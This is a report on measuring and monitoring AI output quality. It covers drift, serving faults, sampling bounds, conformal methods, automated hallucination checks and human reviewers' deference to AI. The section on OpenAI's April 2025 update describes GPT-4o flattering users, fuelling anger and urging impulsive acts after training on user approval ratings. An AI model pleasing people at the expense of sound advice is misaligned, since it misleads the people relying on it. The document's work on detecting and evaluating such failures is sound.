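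None of this shows whether the new version is better or worse, because a new chip, a security fix and a cheaper, cruder copy of the model can all shift the probabilities. To measure quality, the operator has to choose test questions with known answers, and that choice can mislead. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, reported large changes in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 between March and June 2023, including on whether a given number is prime. Many readers took this as proof that the model had become less able.

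Critics objected that the model's behaviour had changed, not its ability. On a test of 100 numbers, 90 of them prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 90 and one that always answers "not prime" scores 10, though neither can identify primes. Chen and colleagues inspected the March model's reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. This suggests the model wasn't only guessing, though eight is a small sample. The dispute matters less to operators than to researchers, because an operator has to fix a tool that starts giving wrong answers whether or not the model could have given the right ones.

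### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update before its full release. OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions and on safety tests, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users liked the update. Some of the experienced staff said that it felt slightly off, but none of the tests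 for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the staff's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The users' approval in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had partly trained the updated model to win that approval. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would therefore have passed the test.

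OpenAI noticed the problem from early usage and user feedback within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B results are good. OpenAI was probably able to act this quickly partly because users can see excessive flattery in a reply, whereas they could notice a clause missing from a summary only if they had read the document.

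### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. Anthropic had not replaced the models themselves.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages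 tended to go to the same wrong server.

On 25 August a wrong setting on another group of servers began to corrupt outputs, and a few people who asked questions in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The last fault arose when new code for choosing the next word exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most likely word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause.

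Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow response. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still finishes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints are also a noisy signal. The programmer Simon Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that reports of a model getting worse often prove unfounded.

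An hourly probe like the one Chauvin and colleagues used might not have done much better at first. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a probe that sends one request an hour will hit it about once every five days, and a single odd result hardly changes an average. Anthropic's remedies included tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve customers.

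Complaints returned in the spring of 2026. In one widely shared post, which Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted, a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
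- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

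The bug in idle sessions had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by staff. Many of those staff were using versions of the product that differed from the public one (InfoQ, 2026).

One user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of the decline without an answer key by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files. They contained 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported. Still, an operator can use the same approach by recording the steps a tool takes as well as its output, and investigating any sudden change in those steps.

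Testing the underlying model directly would not have detected the three changes in 2026, because they were in Anthropic's products and did not affect direct access to the model. An operator who wants to catch such changes has to run test cases through the whole product, with the same settings and instructions its staff use. Even then, tests that always started a new session would have missed the bug that appeared only after an hour's pause.

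## What does checking a sample of outputs guarantee?

Test cases with known answers show how a system handles those cases. To find out how often it is wrong in real use, an operator has to check real outputs, and usually has time to check only some. If the sample is random, the operator can use it to calculate a limit on the average error rate of the outputs it came from, at a stated level of confidence. This limit does not show that a particular output is right, and it applies to later outputs only if nothing important has changed. Statisticians also use checked samples to filter new outputs and to correct a machine's count of errors, but these methods still depend on how people chose and checked the sample.

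### What a random sample shows

The summarising tool from the earlier example writes 10,000 summaries a month, 200 of them with a material error. Suppose the operator picks 300 summaries at random, has someone compare each with its document, and finds six with a material error. The best estimate of the error rate is 6/300, or 2%, but another random sample of 300 might have included three such summaries, or ten.

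The exact 95% interval, the range of error rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of 300 would contain six or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, six or fewer errors would be equally rare. The month's output could therefore include from about 70 to 430 bad summaries. An operator who repeated this every month would get an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

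More checking narrows the interval slowly. With 1,200 checks and 24 errors, it would still run from about 1.3% to 3.0%. 300 checks would give almost as precise an estimate for a million summaries as for 10,000. But every summary must have the same chance of selection. Reviewing only the summaries that the automated check flags would put the tool's error rate too high, at about 26%, and reviewing only the rest would put it too low, at about 0.3%.

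### When the sample contains no errors

If the 300 checks turn up no errors, the tool may still make some. When the true error rate is p, the chance that all n summaries in a sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean checks, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

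Few operators will ever have sampling evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, because showing this takes about 30,000 checks without an error. Those checks would cover three months of the tool's output and, at ten minutes each, take 5,000 hours. A single error among them would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the required maximum, 30,000 checks would find no errors only 22% of the time.

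### Reviewers who miss errors

A clean sample may also mean that the reviewer missed something. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports none. If the true error rate is p and a reviewer catches a share s of errors, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of p × s. After n checks with no errors found, the rule of three limits that rate to 3/n, so the limit on p is 3/(ns). If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, 300 clean checks are equivalent to 210 perfect ones, and the limit on p is 1.4% instead of 1%.

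The operator has to measure s too, for instance by planting known errors among the summaries. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of s is 70%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. If s is 46%, the limit on the tool's error rate rises to 2.2%. Sensitivity also varies with the kind of error. A sentence-by-sentence check misses omissions, so no number of clean checks would put a limit on the omission rate.

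### Single outputs and rare, severe errors

When the average error rate is 2%, some summaries can be much more likely to be wrong than others. In the earlier example, the error rate was 8% for statements given in a second language and 1.3% for all others. A reader can't tell from the average whether a particular summary is safe to use.

The average can also hide the most harmful errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 summaries describe prescriptions, and a wrong dose in any of them could put someone in hospital. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of these. Even if all 15 were right, the error rate for prescription summaries could be as high as 18%. If the operator instead checked 150 prescription summaries and 150 others and found no errors, the upper limit would be about 2% for each group. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator would then need to weight the prescription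 rate by 5% and the rate for the rest by 95%, because the sample has a different mix from the month's output.

Searching may be better than sampling for finding the most dangerous errors. Software could list every summary that gives a dose not found in the source document, and a person could check the whole list. This would find errors that a random sample would probably miss, but the person would not know how many errors the list left out.

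### Conformal risk control

So far the sample has only described the tool's output. Conformal methods use it to set a rule for handling new outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a general version. Suppose the automated check gives each summary a confidence score. The operator releases summaries that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer, aiming for no more than 1% of all summaries to be both wrong and released without review. The steps are:

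1. Pick 1,000 summaries at random and have people label each one right or wrong. This is the calibration set.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong summaries in the set that score above it.
3. Add one to the count, as if the next summary were also wrong and above the threshold, and divide by 1,001.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is 1% or less. Here it may let through nine wrong summaries, since 10/1,001 is just under 1%, but not ten.

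The method works if the new summary is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 summaries is equally likely. The new summary then has the same chance as any other of being both wrong and above the threshold. The method can also control other losses, such as the share of a tumour that a scan-reading model misses, as long as the loss has a maximum and a stricter threshold never increases it.

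The method guarantees that the loss, averaged over possible calibration sets and new cases exchangeable with them, is no higher than the target. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. The operator would then go on using that threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing no more than 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

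The target also applies to all summaries, including those that the operator holds back. If only half of them score above the threshold, up to 2% of the released summaries can be wrong. A strict target also requires many labels. For a target of 1 in 10,000, even a calibration set with no errors must contain at least 9,999 cases. That is fewer than the 30,000 from the rule of three, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average and does not give 95% confidence about the error rate in use.

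### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied a conformal method to the separate claims in an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote an answer, split it into claims, and then wrote five alternative answers. Each claim's score was the number of alternatives in which it appeared. For each calibration answer, Mohri and Hashimoto found the lowest score threshold that left only true claims. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the method takes the 41st smallest of these thresholds, removes every claim in a new answer that scores below it, and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

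The researchers labelled answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from under a third to about 80%, but removed about half the claims. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, still described his newspaper career but omitted his date of birth and award nominations. Results varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. At a target of 80%, one filtered answer in five may still contain a false claim.

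An empty answer can also meet the target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, note that the usual measure counts such an answer as factual. They found that strict targets often left answers empty or too thin to be useful, even when the model had the relevant source text. An operator should therefore report how many answers still have content after filtering and how many of those answer the question.

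### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The conformal guarantee no longer holds under drift, because new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected risk can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. With a target of 1% and a distance of 0.05, the risk could reach 6%. An operator usually can't measure this distance from unlabelled data.

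A change to the system can undermine a guarantee as much as a change in its inputs can. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, using a method that returns a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When they differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case to 50.8%. Only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers, had changed. A supplier could alter either without telling the operator.

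Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee only for the combinations the operator has tested, and it can make the sets of answers larger.

Other methods adjust as conditions change. Adaptive conformal inference makes the threshold stricter after errors and looser after correct outputs, so it needs the correct answers soon after the system responds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested it on data ordered to imitate gradual drift. A fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, and the adaptive one missed in one. When the researchers calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and the runs that met it involved almost no answers.

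*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that aims to keep the risk below its target at every point in a stream of cases. The paper tests it on medical and mathematical questions arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The risk never exceeded the target with this method, whereas with adaptive conformal inference it did so at some point in 15 of the 16 orders. But in nine of the orders, the new method never gave an answer. These extensions weaken the assumption of exchangeability, but they require operators to supply labels promptly or accept unanswered questions.

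### Combining machine and human judgements

An operator who only wants to know the error rate can have a second language model, known as a judge, assess every summary. The judge's raw count may be far from the true number of errors. If it catches 88% of wrong summaries and mistakenly flags 5% of good ones, the figures used earlier, it would flag 6.7% of all summaries when only 2% are wrong.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

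estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled outputs

Suppose people check 500 random summaries and find errors in 10 (2%), while the judge flags 33 of the same summaries (6.6%). The judge overcounts by 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 6.7% gives about 2.1%.

The correction removes the judge's systematic error, but the corrected estimate is not always more precise than one based on the human labels alone. The table gives approximate 95% margins for this example.

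| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.7% | ±0.5 |
| 500 human labels alone | 2.0% | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1% | ±2.0 |
| Tuned version | 2.0% | ±1.1 |

Using the judge alone gives the smallest margin of error but the wrong estimate. The basic version of prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone because errors are rare and the judge's many false alarms add noise. The tuned version, analysed in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Here, using the tuned version is equivalent to adding about 130 human labels.

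The method can save many more human labels when the thing counted is common and the machine is accurate. In the journal version of their paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.

The human labels must come from a random sample of the same outputs that the judge assesses, not from complaints or an earlier test. If the operator used an old set in which 10% of the summaries were wrong, the judge would overcount errors by only 3.3 percentage points on that set, so the corrected estimate for this month would be 3.4% instead of 2%.

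Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction that avoids this problem if the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate have not changed:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (6.66 − 5)/(88 − 5), or 2%, whatever the share of errors in the labelled set. But when errors are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the operator assumed a rate of 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples when the labels are a random sample.

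Using human labels alone may still be better than using them to correct an automated judge. Lee and colleagues examined seven such judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For every judge, the human labels alone gave a more precise result. On an easier set of comparisons, a corrected judge did better than the labels alone.

All of these methods treat the human labels as ground truth, so none of them corrects mistakes in those labels. If the people checking the summaries miss three errors in ten, the error rate estimated by prediction-powered inference will settle near 1.4% instead of the true 2%, however many summaries the judge assesses.

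## Can automated checks catch false outputs?

An automated judge that is poor at spotting individual errors can still help estimate how many there are, if people correct its count. Catching individual errors is harder. The best checks now find more than four in five errors on some tests, but each kind of check detects a particular sign of error, such as answers that vary or a claim that isn't in the source, and misses errors without that sign. When errors are rare, most of the outputs that a check flags may be correct.

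### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives different answers to the same question. When users ask for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a check on this:

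1. Put the same question to the model ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. The check flags answers when the entropy is above a chosen threshold. For longer texts, software first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

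The method needs neither a source document nor labelled errors. In tests on older models such as LLaMA 2, its average AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can raise false alarms when answers differ only in detail, such as when some give a full date and others just the year.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by sampling 15 further answers to each question that a model got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 when they all agreed. The latter range is around chance and often below it, because a repeated error has an entropy of about 0, while correct answers sometimes vary.

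Within the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many errors that they repeated. If that pattern continues, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve.

### Comparison with a source

When a tool works from a document, a check can compare each claim in the output with the text. An error the tool makes repeatedly is then no harder to catch than any other. But the check does not test whether the document is correct, so a summary that repeats the wrong drug name from a medical record will pass. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that incomplete or outdated documents can also make a check flag correct statements.

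Checking an output's claims against its source misses omissions. To find those, a check has to start from the source and identify what the output should have included. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a trial of this approach on a mental health chatbot's replies. OpenAI's o3 model caught every omission, but only 18.6% of its flags were correct.

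Automated checks can also fail when the source document is long. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested detectors that run on ordinary computers. The most consistent one had an AUROC of 0.87 on short answers to questions, but none exceeded 0.57 on summaries, largely because the software cut off long sources before comparing them with the summaries. Checking sentences against separate pieces of the source raised the score by about 12 points but took about 20 times as much computation.

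Some false claims are also harder for automated checks to catch than others. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector for financial text with human labels on 50 outputs. The detector missed 1.1% of overt errors, but 46.6% of errors of magnitude and 45.7% of false claims that the text merely implied.

### Citations and sums

Simple rules can find some errors without a language model. Software can look up a citation in a database, search for a quotation in the cited document or add up a column of figures. These checks need little computing power and give the same result every time. But a calculation can be correct even when its inputs are wrong. If a tool copies last year's revenue and costs into this year's report, the profit will still equal revenue minus costs. A real citation may also fail to support the claim attached to it, so *Legal LLM Hallucination Should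 Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing the link between claim and authority.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested more thorough checks in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They assembled 1,300 legal excerpts, most from US appeal briefs, and inserted errors such as invented cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings into half of the excerpts from briefs. They then gave AI agents a legal database and web search, and tested them on 390 of the excerpts. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

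Missing data caused some of the failures. Free databases often lack page numbers, and even a perfect model could not confirm a page number that it has no way to look up. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The test also contained 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere before deciding.

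### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*. In the published version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report testing three such tools in spring 2024 with more than 200 questions that they had registered in advance, and scoring every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

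LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct and properly sourced.

In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, but the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. A check that the cited case exists would have passed this answer. A LexisNexis executive told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since a citation can be called "hallucination-free" because it is real and still mislead the reader.

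The evidence on newer tools is patchy. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, higher than lawyers working without generative AI. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. The scores also include partial credit, so they cannot be converted into hallucination rates.

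Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that researchers had built from standard parts. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. Many answers can still contain an error when the error rate per claim is low. When GPT-5 answered questions on EU data protection law using keyword search, 1.5% of its claims were unsupported on average, but its answers averaged 18 claims each and 20% contained an error.

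Court records show that errors still get through, but not how often. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' newer tool, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

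### A second model as judge

A second language model used as a judge can recognize a paraphrase or detect that a ruling means the opposite of what a brief claims, which a fixed rule cannot do. The reliability of these judges varies widely.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges and smaller detectors on four sets of summaries with human labels. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so random guessing scores 50%. Every method averaged below 78%. On FaithBench, a deliberately hard set of passages on which earlier detectors had disagreed, the best score was 68.8%.

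The researchers then showed the judge nine other summaries of the same passage, with human notes on their errors. With this help, OpenAI's o3-mini caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). An operator checking a new document won't usually have nine labelled summaries of it, so o3-mini's score without them is a better guide to how it would perform in ordinary use.

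Training a detector on one kind of text can help. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert unsupported claims into human-written peer reviews of scientific papers. Four existing detectors were almost no better than chance at telling which reviews contained such claims. A detector trained on the inserted errors caught every error that experts had marked in genuine reviews. But as with o3's search for omissions, catching every error can come with many false alarms.

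These results may not carry over to other uses. Judges based on OpenAI's GPT models missed 90.7% of hallucinations in the mental health replies, and the same approach missed 98.4% in a second dataset. An operator therefore has to test a judge on labelled examples of output from its own tool.

Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reconsidered cases where a model disagreed with the original labels. They often disagreed with one another, and seeing the model's reasons influenced their decisions. They may have corrected real mistakes in the labels, or been persuaded to reject correct ones.

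### Why most flags can be wrong

Tests of detectors usually contain a far higher share of errors than a tool produces in normal use. In FaithBench, for example, more than half of the summaries were bad, while the summarising tool in the earlier example gets only 200 of its 10,000 monthly summaries wrong. Suppose a check on that tool catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, roughly as o3-mini does when given labelled examples. It would catch 160 errors, miss 40 and raise 980 false alarms, so only 14% of its 1,140 flags would be correct.

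The general formula, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The false-alarm rate matters so much because it applies to the 9,800 good summaries, while sensitivity applies only to the 200 bad ones. The table shows the effect of improving each one separately.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
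|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 100% | 10% | 200 | 0 | 980 | 17% |
| 80% | 1% | 160 | 40 | 98 | 62% |

The weaker check in the first row is still useful. A flagged summary has a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for all summaries and about 0.5% for unflagged ones. But if software automatically blocked every flagged summary, the operator would lose about six good summaries for each bad one blocked. Reviewing all the flagged summaries at ten minutes each would take 190 hours a month.

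As the tool improves, a smaller share of the check's flags are correct. If the number of bad summaries fell to 100 a month, the same check would catch 80 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this, because a check that never flags anything would judge 98% of the tool's summaries correctly. One detector in the mental health study passed every reply and still scored 86% to 90% for accuracy.

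### Why checks can fail together

An operator might add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If both have 80% sensitivity and their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch 32 of the 40 errors the first missed, leaving 8. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors, and the second catches only half of the 40, 20 remain. The second check also adds false alarms. If the mistakes are unrelated, the number of good summaries with at least one flag would rise from 980 to 1,862.

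Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

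Tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a model judging the tool's output will probably pass a mistake it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

Tan and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues count only those that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore help, but less than it would if its errors were independent of the first model's.

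Adding more model judges does not always help. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four judges with labelled examples had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, while o3-mini, one of the four, scored 84.0% alone. Combining different kinds of check, such as a database lookup and a language model, probably avoids shared mistakes better than using several similar models.

### Learning to detect errors from examples

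Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could learn to recognise hallucination from true statements alone. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector sees true statements from the real world one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether the language model ever produces a false statement.

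For a detector that has seen only true examples, catching false outputs is provably just as hard as working out which possible world is the real one, an old problem in learning theory that is unsolvable for most collections of possible worlds. Suppose a tool claims that invoices numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end all exist. They may all be real, or the real ones may stop at some number. A detector that has seen only real invoices, with numbers up to 100, cannot tell whether number 101 doesn't exist or just hasn't come up yet. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the same problem arises at every number.

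Detection becomes possible if people also show the detector false statements labelled as false. The detector then treats the tool as sound until it finds one that the tool would produce. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable collection of worlds, provided that each possible statement eventually appears with a correct label.

The theorem does not rule out useful detectors, because it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular summary is wrong, and its detector has no source document to consult. Semantic entropy works without labelled errors, but it catches only some errors and comes with no guarantee. Tamber and colleagues improved detection by using labelled summaries, which is consistent with the theorem but does not test it. The proof sets no upper limit on how many labels a detector needs, and in practice people have to supply them.

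## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In the last example, an automated check caught 160 of 200 bad summaries, missed 40 and raised 980 false alarms. An operator who adds human reviewers after such a check expects them to dismiss the false alarms and, ideally, find some of the 40 missed summaries. Experiments give reason to doubt that they will, because teachers, radiologists and physicians have all accepted wrong answers from AI systems in their own fields, sometimes with the correct answer in plain view. People also underuse correct AI advice, so a general warning to trust it less could reduce accuracy as much as it improves it. Some changes to the way people review help, but reviewers who miss the same cases as the software add much less protection than an operator would expect from their success rate alone.

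### Wrong marks with the answers supplied

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on a review task that needed almost no judgement. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. That mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had set the mark and others that an AI system had, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

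A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points. With the harsh mark, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when they believed a colleague had set it and 1.59 when they believed an AI had. These raw averages differ by about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. With the lenient mark, who teachers believed had set it made no significant difference.

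For an operator, the averages under both labels matter more than the gap between them. When a colleague had supposedly marked too harshly, teachers' final marks still contained nearly half of the original error, and about 60% of it when the mark was too lenient, even though the list in front of them gave the answer. Some of this may reflect teachers' own ideas of fair marking, which can't be ruled out because no group marked the same work without a suggested mark. The teachers also had little at stake, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

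Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark, though the differences between groups are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers gave their opinion of the marker only after setting their own marks, and they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions.

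### Doctors given faulty advice

An older experiment on mammograms found a far larger effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

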